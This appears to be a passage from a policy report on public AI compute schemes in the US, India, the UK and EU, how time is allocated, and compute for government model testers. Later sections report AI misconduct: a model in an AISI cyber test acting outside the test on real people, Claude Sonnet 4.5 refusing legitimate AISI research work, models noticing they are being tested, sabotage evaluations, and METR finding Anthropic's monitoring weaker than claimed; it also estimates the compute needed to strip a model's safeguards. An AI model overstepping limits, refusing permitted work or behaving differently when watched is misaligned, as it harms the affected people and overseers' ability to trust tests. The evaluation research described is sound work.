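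In NSF's announcement of the hubs, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that regional partners can provide compute at a scale that no federal program "could achieve alone". The task force's plan would have tested that claim, but spending $100 million on staff and training cannot. The first applications were due on 4 November 2026, so it will take time to see how much new compute the hubs attract.

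### India and the UK pay in different ways

India's government approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 and invited private companies to offer AI chips at agreed prices. Approved researchers, students, start-ups and public bodies choose a provider, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill. By late 2025, providers had offered about 38,000 chips, at an average price to users of around 65 rupees (roughly €0.65) an hour.

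That is a third of the €2 that EngGPT2's developers assumed, but the average includes cheaper chips than the H100. If users pay 60% of the full price, the government's share is about 43 rupees an hour, so it can support a million GPU-hours for around €430,000. Renting them outright at €2 would cost more than four times as much. Users still have to pay the rest, which for one *Deep Ignorance* model would be about €7,300 at the average price. A funded laboratory could afford that, but most students could not.

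The scheme is also a way to build a domestic industry, because it gives Indian data-centre companies a reason to buy chips: they know subsidised customers will want to use them. A country that relied only on credits donated by American companies would get computing power but no new domestic suppliers.

The UK's planned cloud service for the AI Research Resource (AIRR) is closer to ordinary procurement. The government would rent the computing power and decide who uses it, and could offer it free, like time on Isambard-AI. The government's early estimate is £250 million until March 2030, or about £208 million before VAT. At the €2 price (roughly £1.73) per GPU-hour, that would buy about 120 million hours, as much as Isambard-AI could provide by running continuously for two and a half years.

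Unlike a supercomputer, a cloud service can offer newer chips as they appear, but the contract determines whether AIRR can use them. If the government commits to a fixed price for particular chips until 2030, it takes on much of the risk of ageing hardware without owning anything at the end. A contract that lets it change chips and suppliers would avoid that risk, but companies usually give their largest discounts to customers who commit for several years.

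### Countries with little compute of their own

National schemes mostly serve people in the country that funds them. NAIRR is for researchers in the United States, and the CREATE AI Act would keep that rule. A scientist in Malawi can work with an American team, but can't apply alone.

Europe has gone furthest in sharing across borders. In October 2025, EuroHPC selected 13 AI Factory Antennas, national centres that help local users work remotely on a supercomputer in another country. They include centres in Moldova, North Macedonia and Serbia. An antenna costs a small country far less than buying a machine, and provides local staff who know the users and their language. But another government hosts the machine, and the country's data may have to go abroad.

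Most poorer countries outside Europe have no comparable arrangement and rely on company credits, foreign aid or partnerships between universities. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend a strategy for public-interest compute that covers fine-tuning and running models as well as developing them. A health ministry that wants an assistant in a local language could adapt an open-weight model with a few chips, but would then have to pay for inference every day. With only a one-off grant of training time, the ministry could not afford to run the model.

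### Do these schemes strengthen the cloud companies?

In October 2021, while the task force was still working, the AI Now Institute and the research organisation Data & Society objected to the idea of NAIRR. In *Democratize AI?*, they argued that the resource would probably depend on infrastructure from the same few technology companies whose dominance it was meant to reduce. More researchers could use that infrastructure, but the companies would still control it. They also questioned whether the government should assume that more AI research was in the public interest.

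Renting or subsidising commercial cloud compute could strengthen the companies that supply it. Public spending on cloud services adds to their revenue. Researchers who build their software around one company's tools find it hard to switch, and students trained on those tools keep using them in their next jobs. Researchers who rely on a company's cloud credits may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it.

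Supporters reply that governments can't keep up alone. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF’s Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* finds that the cost of computing hardware is rising faster than public investment, and urges NSF to form partnerships with suppliers and other agencies. Without NAIRR, many researchers would still use the large clouds, but each would negotiate alone and some couldn't afford access. A national programme can bargain for all of them and offer several suppliers through one website.

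The pilot's record supports AI Now's argument about control more than its argument about money. Companies mostly donated their resources to NAIRR, so it hasn't paid them large sums of public money. It has also offered chips from Intel, Cerebras and other rivals of Nvidia, and many of its machines belong to universities. But the newest large public machines in the table all use Nvidia chips. The operations centre can't buy alternatives, so if public machines close without replacement, NAIRR will depend more on donors each year. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, endorses the CREATE AI Act. This suggests that the industry doesn't regard NAIRR as a threat, though it doesn't make the bill a bad one.

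Donations can also be a poor fit for what researchers need. According to slides from the NAIRR Pilot, researchers were using 80% of partner resources after the first year. That is a good result for a new programme, but the figure counts every resource that had some use, however few of its hours people used. The pilot hasn't published the data most useful for judging AI Now's objection, such as how many users later became paying customers of a donor, or how often they published research critical of one.

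The objection about money applies more to India and the UK, because their schemes pay cloud companies. India's subsidies go to domestic providers that compete with the large American companies, although those providers still buy most of their chips from Nvidia. The effect of the UK's service will depend on who wins the contract.

Researchers who get compute from the government instead of a company still face some risks to their independence. Brandi Geurkink, who leads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that publicly funded schemes also need safeguards against political interference. Her concern has a precedent at the NSF, which began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* notes that some of those grants dealt with detecting deepfakes.

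Contracts and programme rules can reduce both kinds of dependence. A government can insist that users may publish without the supplier's approval and move their data out without a fee. It can also pay for staff who help researchers adapt their software to more than one kind of chip. The House committee amended the CREATE AI Act to require that NAIRR's resources be able to work together, which should make switching easier. Governments can impose such rules more easily on a company that wants a contract than on one that donates computing.

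## Who gets time on public machines, and on what conditions

A government influences research by how it allocates time on its computers as well as by how many it buys. A public machine has a limited number of hours, and an hour given to a fusion model is unavailable to other projects. Whoever writes the criteria and sets the order of the queue therefore has some control over which questions researchers can study.

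The UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) allocated most of the time on Isambard-AI, while the University of Bristol, which hosts the machine, had 5% (Williams, 2025, *The Isambards*). In its compute roadmap, DSIT criticised the UK's older allocation systems for being slow and more focused on keeping machines busy than on results. It promised "Big bets over small wins", which meant favouring large research programmes that might produce breakthroughs. It also promised "Inclusivity, but not equality", which meant that anyone can apply but the government won't spread the time thinly.

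The roadmap divides time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR) into three tracks. The first is for general use, mainly short projects by researchers, public bodies and companies. The second is for scientific missions that the government has chosen, such as fusion and medical research. The third is reserved for the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. These two bodies decide for themselves how to use their share.

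The choice of missions has already affected safety research. The grant terms for Isambard-AI, in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, put AI safety research first among the machine's purposes. But the 2026 open call gave priority to AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. A safety researcher could apply under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms, but would have to present the work as a contribution to science.

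The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot now gives AI safety less prominence than it did at first. Its first call, in 2024, emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including work on testing models and making them easier to interpret. By January 2026, its list of focus areas began with AI methods for scientific discovery and included interpretability, security and trust under that item, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026).

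### One application from start to finish

The UK government's *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI in 2026, about a sixth of the machine's annual capacity. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, to use over 6 or 12 months. The award includes no money, so a university lecturer training a model to predict the properties of new materials, for example, would have to pay the team from other grants.

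Reviewers score the application on four criteria. The project must fit a priority area and promise credible results. It must be ambitious or novel, or be impossible without AIRR. The applicant must have used GPUs before and must show that further progress depends on more of them. The application must also explain any ethical issues and how the team will manage them.

UKRI first checks that the lecturer is eligible. The applicants then review each other's proposals, a method called distributed peer review. The lecturer has three to four weeks to rate up to five proposals from one to five stars and write comments on each. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, applicants lose their own application if they miss the deadline or keep giving low scores without good reasons. UKRI also separates the reviewers into pools so that the lecturer's scores can't affect the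 ranking of their own proposal.

UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets time first, and any hours left over go to the middle tier. If there isn't enough time for everyone in a tier, UKRI can choose partly at random. UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which has taken over DSIT's role, make the final decision. The 2026 call closed on 17 July, and the first projects could start on 24 August. The government can pause an approved project to make room for urgent national work.

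One argument for allocating supercomputer time by lottery is that reviewers can't reliably tell the 40th best proposal from the 41st. A lottery could also make the effect of compute easier to measure than a ranking with a cut-off would, because only chance separates the applicants who get time from those who don't.

Companies can apply too, but under subsidy rules they must pay part of the cost. For a small company, computing time can make up at most 70% of a project's eligible costs for a feasibility study, and at most 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. If 100,000 GPU-hours are worth €200,000, the company would have to spend at least €86,000 of its own money on a feasibility study, or €244,000 on experimental development.

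Smaller requests go through simpler routes, which the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) lists in *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The table also includes the offer for start-ups.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | Researchers in UK organisations |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | Small and medium-sized UK companies |
| AI open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Projects in the government's priority areas |
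| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million | Start-ups that the unit backs |

The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, has proposals reviewed by experts rather than fellow applicants. Its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) lists excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation as the criteria. Time is awarded in "first-arrived-first-served order", and successful teams get access within a month of each cut-off date. This is quick, but a very good proposal may get no time because an adequate one arrived earlier. LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*, from the supercomputer centre in Finland, promises companies approval within four working days if they are experienced users and need up to 50,000 GPU-hours.

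### Time for companies the government backs

Start-ups that the Sovereign AI Unit supports can each get up to 1 million free GPU-hours. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* names the first recipients. The unit bought a stake in Callosum, which makes software for running AI systems, and gave computing time to six others, including Prima Mente, which uses AI to study biology, and Cosine, which sells a coding assistant. If all six used the full million hours, their total would be three-quarters of what the 2026 open call offered to the whole country.

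A reasonable argument for these awards is that a young company may need a lot of compute before it has anything to sell. At €2 an hour, a million GPU-hours would cost it €2 million. But the awards seem to conflict with the standard rules for Isambard-AI, under which users must "not use the System for any commercial use". The start-ups may have separate terms, because the rules allow the university to agree in writing to projects that don't have a UKRI award. If so, the government should publish those terms, because taxpayers can't otherwise tell what they get in return, which might be shares in the company, published research, or only the hope of jobs and tax revenue.

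### Many small grants or a few large ones

The size of the government's awards reflects its preference for big bets. An earlier AIRR route, which UKRI ran on Isambard-AI and Dawn, offered 2 million GPU-hours in awards of 50,000 to 150,000. The 2026 open call took over that route's subject area and raised the maximum award to 1.4 million GPU-hours.

The call's 8 million GPU-hours can be split in many ways. At 40% utilisation and the European Commission's figure for the chip's speed, one GPU-hour provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The largest model that a team can train then depends on how much text it uses for each parameter:

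parameters = √(training compute ÷ (6 × tokens per parameter))

A common rule of thumb is that training on 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. The Swiss team behind Apertus used about 214, which produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The table shows both ratios.

| How to split 8 million GPU-hours | Compute for each project (FLOP) | Largest model at 20 tokens per parameter | Largest model at 214 tokens per parameter |
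|---|---|---|---|
| 800 projects with 10,000 each | 1.4 × 10²² | 11 billion parameters | 3 billion |
| 160 projects with 50,000 each | 7.1 × 10²² | 24 billion | 7 billion |
| 8 projects with 1 million each | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 109 billion | 33 billion |
| 1 project with all 8 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 308 billion | 94 billion |

These are upper limits, since they leave no time for experiments or failed runs. The call's rules also exclude the last option.

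A single project given all the hours would have 160 times as much compute as one given 50,000, but its model would be only about 13 times as large. A larger model also needs more training text, so compute grows with the square of model size. Concentrating the hours therefore gives up many projects for a fairly modest increase in model size. If the hours were split among 160 teams, they could test many different ideas, and each team could train about three models of the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*.

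Large awards make sense when the result depends on scale, such as when a team wants to test whether a safety method that works at 7 billion parameters still works at 100 billion, or to build an open model that hundreds of other groups will use. For most other research, nobody knows in advance which ideas will succeed, which is a good reason to fund more of them. Small experiments can also lead to big results, so large projects should not always take priority.

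### Who ends up with the time

From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive universities had about 71% of the users of US national computing resources and three-quarters of the computing time. Their users got only about a fifth more time on average than users from elsewhere. Most of the concentration therefore comes from who gets access, and much less from the size of the awards.

That doesn't prove the system is unfair, because these universities also employ a large share of the people who do computational research. But applying takes time and support that smaller institutions often lack. Allen and Taufer point out that calls with short deadlines favour institutions that already have teams and partnerships in place. In an extreme case, the UK government published the first Sovereign AI call for researchers on 30 June 2025 and closed it a week later. A group with a project ready could answer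 the 17 questions in time, but one that first had to find a partner probably couldn't.

Simple applications help newcomers more than large awards do. NAIRR accepts research proposals of up to three pages at any time. For a start-up allocation, it asks for an online form and at most one extra page, and reviews the request within two weeks. AIRR's Gateway route can serve a similar purpose. The open call is harder for newcomers because it requires experience with GPUs, and academics must be lecturers or the equivalent to lead a project. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* does allow research software engineers, who often know the machines best, to lead projects.

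### What users have to agree to

Most conditions on public compute concern openness, security and lawful use. Everyone who uses Isambard-AI accepts the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, in which they "undertake to disseminate the useful results" of their research. In the United States, the first NAIRR call required all project results to be "open and publishable", and Dahan and colleagues list open research products as a requirement in 2026. Similarly, ACCESS, which allocates time on many US university supercomputers, makes awards for "open research intended for publication" under its *Acceptable Use Policy*. EuroHPC asks for less. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, users of its AI Factories generally agree to acknowledge the machine in their publications, "contribute to dissemination events" and write a final report. Individual calls can add conditions.

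Security rules vary by machine. Users of Isambard-AI must comply with both British and American export controls, and can send data only to and from places that the university or UKRI has approved. They can't use it for work classified above "OFFICIAL", the lowest level of UK government classification, so the defence projects invited by the first Sovereign AI call can't use secret data. NAIRR requires everyone on a project to work through an eligible organisation in the United States, but only a few machines are restricted to US citizens.

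BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans a long list of uses, most of which are also banned on university networks. It prohibits breaking into computers, mining cryptocurrency for non-research purposes and trying to identify people from anonymised data. Researchers who need to study terrorist material must first get written permission from an ethics committee. The policy doesn't mention models that could help someone make a biological weapon, although its general bans on crime and terrorism would cover anyone who did so on purpose.

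Enforcement seems to rely mainly on someone noticing a problem. In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what monitoring and audits would stop people using AIRR to train models in breach of copyright. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the conditions are binding and that users who break them can lose access or computing time. She described investigations after a suspected breach but no routine audits.

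### Whether anyone has to test the finished model

None of these rules requires a team that trains a large model to test it for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. AIRR's ethics criterion comes closest, but reviewers apply it to a plan, before the model exists, and they may work in a different field. The grant terms require ethics approval for work that needs it. But university ethics committees were set up mainly to protect human participants and their data, so they may never review a project that trains a model on public protein sequences.

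The law covers part of the gap. Isambard-AI's terms require users to follow the EU's AI Act where it applies, and the Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. On the assumptions above, training such a model would take about 7 million GPU-hours, five times the largest award in the open call. A project could reach the threshold only by building on an existing large model or by also using other computers.

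The EU has made one much larger award of computing time. In February 2026 the European Commission launched a competition to train an open European model with at least 400 billion parameters. The single winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, according to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn. The conditions include open weights and "Full alignment with the EU AI Act", according to *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, from the Italian supercomputing centre CINECA.

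The prize would provide enough compute to pass 10²⁵ FLOP if EuroHPC's machines together equalled about 32,000 of Isambard-AI's chips. They probably do, since JUPITER alone has about 24,000. If EUROPA uses its full share, the AI Act will therefore probably require it to evaluate the model. Evaluation is especially important for an open model, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

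A funder could easily require the same of smaller projects. The open call has room for at most five awards of the maximum size, so UKRI could ask each team that wins one to test its model and report the results before publishing the weights. UKRI would also need to change the duty to publish, so that a team that finds its model is good at designing toxins can keep the weights private without breaking the terms.

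### The worry about dangerous capabilities

Sharing compute more widely could help more people build something harmful, but the awards are probably too small for anyone to train a harmful model from scratch. The largest award in the open call provides about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of the upper limit Anthropic gave for the training compute of most of its 2026 models. Anyone can already download open-weight models stronger than what a university team could train with that much compute.

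Adapting an existing model takes much less compute than training a new one. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens, for example to remove its safeguards or teach it more about viruses, takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 300 GPU-hours. Even a 10,000-hour Gateway award would cover more than 30 such runs, so limiting the size of awards doesn't prevent this kind of misuse.

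But the same 300 hours would cost about €600 from a commercial cloud. AIRR applicants have to give their name and employer and describe their project to officials, which makes a public supercomputer a poor choice for someone with bad intentions. The greater risk is that well-meaning researchers build a biological model and publish it, as the rules encourage, without realising that it could also be used for harm. Funders should therefore choose which projects get extra checks more by subject than by size. For example, a small model that designs viruses deserves more attention than a large one that predicts the strength of alloys.

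### Who should decide

Three groups have helped decide who gets time on AIRR. Officials choose the priorities and run the Sovereign AI track. For the AI for Science call in November 2025, the government appointed independent scientists and computing experts to judge the proposals, according to *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025). In the 2026 open call, applicants judged one another's proposals.

Ministers answer to Parliament and can redirect a machine in an emergency, which no panel of scientists has the authority to do, but they have a reason to prefer projects that make good announcements. Experts are better at judging whether a proposal will work and whether it needs a million hours of computing time, but they take time to recruit and may favour laboratories they know. Applicants can review each other's proposals quickly and at no cost, though some will have to judge work outside their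 own subject.

In the American system, the companies that donate resources to NAIRR also sit on the committee that matches approved projects to machines. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to stay hidden from the other suppliers. This is useful protection for researchers who study a donor's products, but it means giving up the donated resources.

A more ambitious alternative is to let users make the rules. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) contrasts AI resources that companies own or states regulate with those governed by a community of their users. The article builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for showing that communities can manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without ruining them. Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted tended to share eight features,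 including clear rules on who belongs, monitoring, and penalties that grow with the offence.

As with irrigation water, one person's use of computing time leaves less for others. AIRR also has some of Ostrom's features. It defines who can apply, and BriCS handles minor breaches itself but can end access for serious ones. Garrido-Merchán thinks a commons differs most clearly from a company or a regulator in letting the people affected help change the rules, and AIRR lacks this feature. Its applicants score proposals, but they have no vote on the priority areas or on how much time goes to start-ups. DSIT promised a UK Compute Community Forum where users could help shape what the government buys, but only by giving advice.

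Full control by users would probably work less well for a supercomputer than for an irrigation canal, where farmers share the same water for decades and can see what their neighbours take. Most AIRR projects last a year or less, and the taxpayers who fund the machine aren't among its users. Researchers as a group also have little reason to impose safety tests on themselves. It makes more sense for ministers to set the purposes in public, for experts or applicants to choose the projects, and for users to have a formal say in the rules.

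Any of these systems would be easier to judge if the public could see its allocations. NAIRR's website lists the leader of every project and gives information about the allocation. If AIRR did the same for every track and included the number of hours, anyone could check how much time went to start-ups and to safety research.

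## Compute for the government bodies that test AI models

Governments usually know less about a powerful AI model than the company that sells it. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure for themselves what AI systems can do, and keep measuring as the systems change. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They gave the example of NIST, the US standards agency, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that they worked significantly better for some demographic groups than for others.

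Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the core of this work in-house, so that officials would learn the technology, reuse their tools for new questions and depend less on outsiders. The two predicted that companies would otherwise pay for measurement that served their own commercial interests.

The case for giving government testers their own compute is that they would depend less on the companies whose models they test. A government can't judge a company's claims about a model without testing it. Testing takes compute, skilled staff and access to the model, and a developer that supplies all three can influence the result, even without meaning to.

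A government can learn something without running tests, such as by reading a company's internal records. But those records mostly describe tests the company designed, and officials who have never run such a test will struggle to spot a weak one. A bigger difficulty is that a government with enough chips still needs staff and access to the models. Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to company information and expected governments to test what any customer could buy. That was reasonable for facial recognition, but for frontier models it would exclude unreleased models and versions with their safeguards switched off.

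### How reliance on a developer weakens a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run into several of these problems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. Three came from Anthropic, including an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.

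In each test, another AI model played the user and made up realistic results for the tested model's commands. This evaluator could also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. An automated grader then looked for sabotage, and people checked a sample of the cases it flagged. Every case they checked was a false alarm.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the evaluator and one of the four models tested. The team chose it because it performed best in early trials, but an evaluator may fail to detect faults it shares with the model being tested. The early version of Opus 4.5 wasn't available for one comparison, so the team used the released version. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice to help with AISI's research, once when asked to format descriptions of the test scenarios.

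Anthropic let the team read its models' full reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers, but the team had no such access for GPT-5. This reasoning can show whether a model suspects it is being tested, which may make it behave better than usual. When the models could reason first, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned the possibility in the text the team could read, but it may have done so in its hidden reasoning.

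Public compute could have solved some of these problems, though it would not have revealed GPT-5's reasoning. If AISI ran an open-weight evaluator on its own chips, no company could change or withdraw it, though it would probably be less capable. Using its own chips would also keep test questions private. A developer that hosts a test can see the questions unless a contract prevents it, and if the questions end up in training data, the next model may score well without being any safer.

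### What testers use compute for

The simplest use of this compute is running an open-weight model. Testers download the weights, load them onto enough chips and ask the model questions, such as how to make a nerve agent, and specialists grade the answers. A trillion-parameter model fits on 32 H100s, which could probably generate answers to 10,000 questions in an hour or two.

Agent tests take much longer because the tester gives the model a goal and tools and lets it work for hours. In one such test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet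 access by default in its cyber tests.

Testers repeat each test because a model can act differently every time. Behaviour that occurs in a fifth of runs shows up quickly, but rare behaviour doesn't. If a model does something dangerous in a share *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For something that happens once in a thousand runs, 43 runs give only a 4% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs. Suppose that AISI wanted to do this with a trillion-parameter open-weight model, that each run lasted ten hours, and that 32 chips could handle ten runs at a time:

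3,000 runs × 10 hours × 32 chips ÷ 10 runs at a time = 96,000 GPU-hours

The test would cost about €190,000 at €2 per GPU-hour, or occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 18 hours. These figures depend heavily on how many runs the chips can handle at once. If they could handle only one, the test would take 960,000 GPU-hours.

Testers also fine-tune models to bring out hidden abilities. A model may refuse a dangerous request although it could answer, or do badly at a task because nobody has trained it to use the right tools. The testers train it a little further on examples of the behaviour they want, then repeat the test. This shows what a criminal with the weights could achieve. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 300 GPU-hours, and useful experiments can be much smaller. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, used only two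 H100s for all its experiments.

Interpretability work often needs a lot of storage but relatively little computation. A tester might record a model's internal values while it processes true and false statements, then look for a pattern that distinguishes the true ones from the false ones. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 values per token. At 16 bits per value, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token. Running the model over a billion tokens would take only about 100 GPU-hours, but storing all these values would take 1,300 terabytes. Researchers therefore tend to record only a few layers or a small sample of text.

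Small training experiments help testers find out what causes a problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026), which studied how training data leads image models to produce unsafe pictures, used 21 training runs. Eight of these repeated two of the set-ups with different random starting points, to check that the results weren't due to chance. Training took about 2,581 H100 GPU-hours, and sorting nearly 8 million training images with another AI model took about 370 more. The original experiments used about 3,400 GPU-hours in total, which Isambard-AI could supply in under 40 minutes.

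The table adds up an ambitious year of testing and research on these assumptions.

| Work in one year | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 10 agent tests of 3,000 runs each | 960,000 |
| 100 fine-tuning runs on a billion tokens each | 30,000 |
| 20 experiments that each train six models like those in *Deep Ignorance* | 1,360,000 |
| Total | 2,350,000 |

This is about 5% of what Isambard-AI can provide in a year. Renting it would cost €4.7 million, slightly less than employing 50 researchers at €100,000 each. A testing body therefore needs dependable access to a share of a public machine, which is far less compute than a frontier company's cluster provides.

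### What AISI was promised and what it has done

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had funded with an initial £100 million. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised the new institute "priority access" to the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models, but the government said only that it would "seek" the same for AISI.

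The founding paper also limited what AISI could do with its results. The institute would not be a regulator, certify any model as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, points out that ministers set up AISI without legislation. No founding law therefore requires companies to let AISI test their models, though a company that refuses may be breaking a promise.

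In its 2025 compute roadmap, DSIT replaced priority access to AIRR with a reserved track, which AISI can use to evaluate models, analyse frontier risks and do red-teaming (attacking a model to find weaknesses in its safeguards). Reserved time suits testers because a powerful open-weight model can appear without warning, and they need chips that week. But DSIT didn't say how many GPU-hours it would reserve, so outsiders can't tell whether AISI gets 1% of AIRR's capacity or 20%.

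There is little public evidence of how AISI has used Isambard-AI. The clearest example comes from Geodesic Research, an outside group funded by philanthropists, which used the machine for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a study of the middle stage of a model's training. The group wrote that the work would not have been possible without AISI's grant of computing time. AISI seems to act partly as a small funder, which helps safety researchers who would struggle to fit their work into AIRR's science-focused calls. Geodesic also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and grade results, so it still depended partly on the developers even with access to public chips.

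*Deep Ignorance*, for which AISI researchers helped train models from scratch, is a better example of work that needs many chips than the sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues. Those tests covered only closed models, whose weights AISI couldn't download, and the paper doesn't mention Isambard-AI or any other public compute, so the tests can't be credited to Isambard-AI.

AISI may be unable to run its most sensitive tests on Isambard-AI. In 2023 the UK government argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Isambard-AI's standard terms ban work classified above OFFICIAL, so a test based on secret information about biological weapons would need a more secure computer.

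Security also affects model access, because a company will hesitate to send its best model to a government machine that foreign spies might hack. DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have set up a joint research programme to protect model weights without making the computers slower or less reliable, according to the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*. If the research succeeded, developers would have one less reason to keep a model on their own machines during a test.

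### The American and European testing bodies

The US counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. CAISI tests closed models under voluntary agreements with companies, and its 2025 terms gave it no power to demand a model. It needs no permission to test open-weight models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of several from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

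The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when documents don't settle whether its developer has complied, or to investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (the connection software uses to send requests to a model) or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, a developer that refuses has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

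The AI Act doesn't reserve any compute for these evaluations. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, and contractors can use their own chips. The EU also has a share of the time on EuroHPC's supercomputers, including half of JUPITER's. The year of testing in the table above would take about 2% of that half, so the Commission should easily find enough compute if it decides that testing deserves it.

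In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give a government testing programme both compute and legal powers. The programme would be run by the Department of Energy, which already owns supercomputers and employs scientists with clearance for nuclear secrets. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those that released such a model without complying would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. A 2024 bill from Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski also included a risk evaluation programme at the department, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The newer bill will lapse too unless it passes by early January 2027.

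| Body | Compute | Power to demand a model | Access to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Reserved track on AIRR, of undisclosed size | None in its founding terms | Voluntary, and has included unreleased models |
| CAISI (US) | Depends on NIST's budget and partners | None in its 2025 terms | Voluntary agreements |
| AI Office (EU) | None reserved in the AI Act | Yes, with fines for refusal | Legal right to request it |
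| Proposed Department of Energy programme | The department's own supercomputers | Yes, above 10²⁶ FLOP | Could include the weights |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would solve more of the testers' problems than any existing arrangement, but its threshold would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The department would have no right to test those models, even if it owned a very fast computer.

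### Models that stay on the developer's machines

Government testers usually access a closed model on chips that its developer owns or rents. They can use the government's own chips for useful supporting work, such as hosting a simulated network, grading thousands of transcripts, or trying out a test on an open-weight model before using their limited time with the closed one. The developer still decides which version of the closed model the testers see and for how long.

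The strongest models may not be available to testers. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. It has no plans to release the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A law that only restricts releases gives a government little control over a model that its developer keeps internal.

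A model can also be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, for example if it sabotages research its developer asks it to do. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily. A government that tested only the products on sale would miss these risks, however much compute it had.

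### What METR's reviewers were missing

METR's reviews of Anthropic are some of the best evidence on whether outsiders lack compute or information. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument using only the internal version of the report.

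Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

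The review was based on a single document. Jurkovic and colleagues needed the records behind it, and more chips would not have helped much. METR had less access then than it got later. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

Extra documents had not been enough in an earlier case either. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research, and it gave METR non-public material to support this. METR still concluded, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim.

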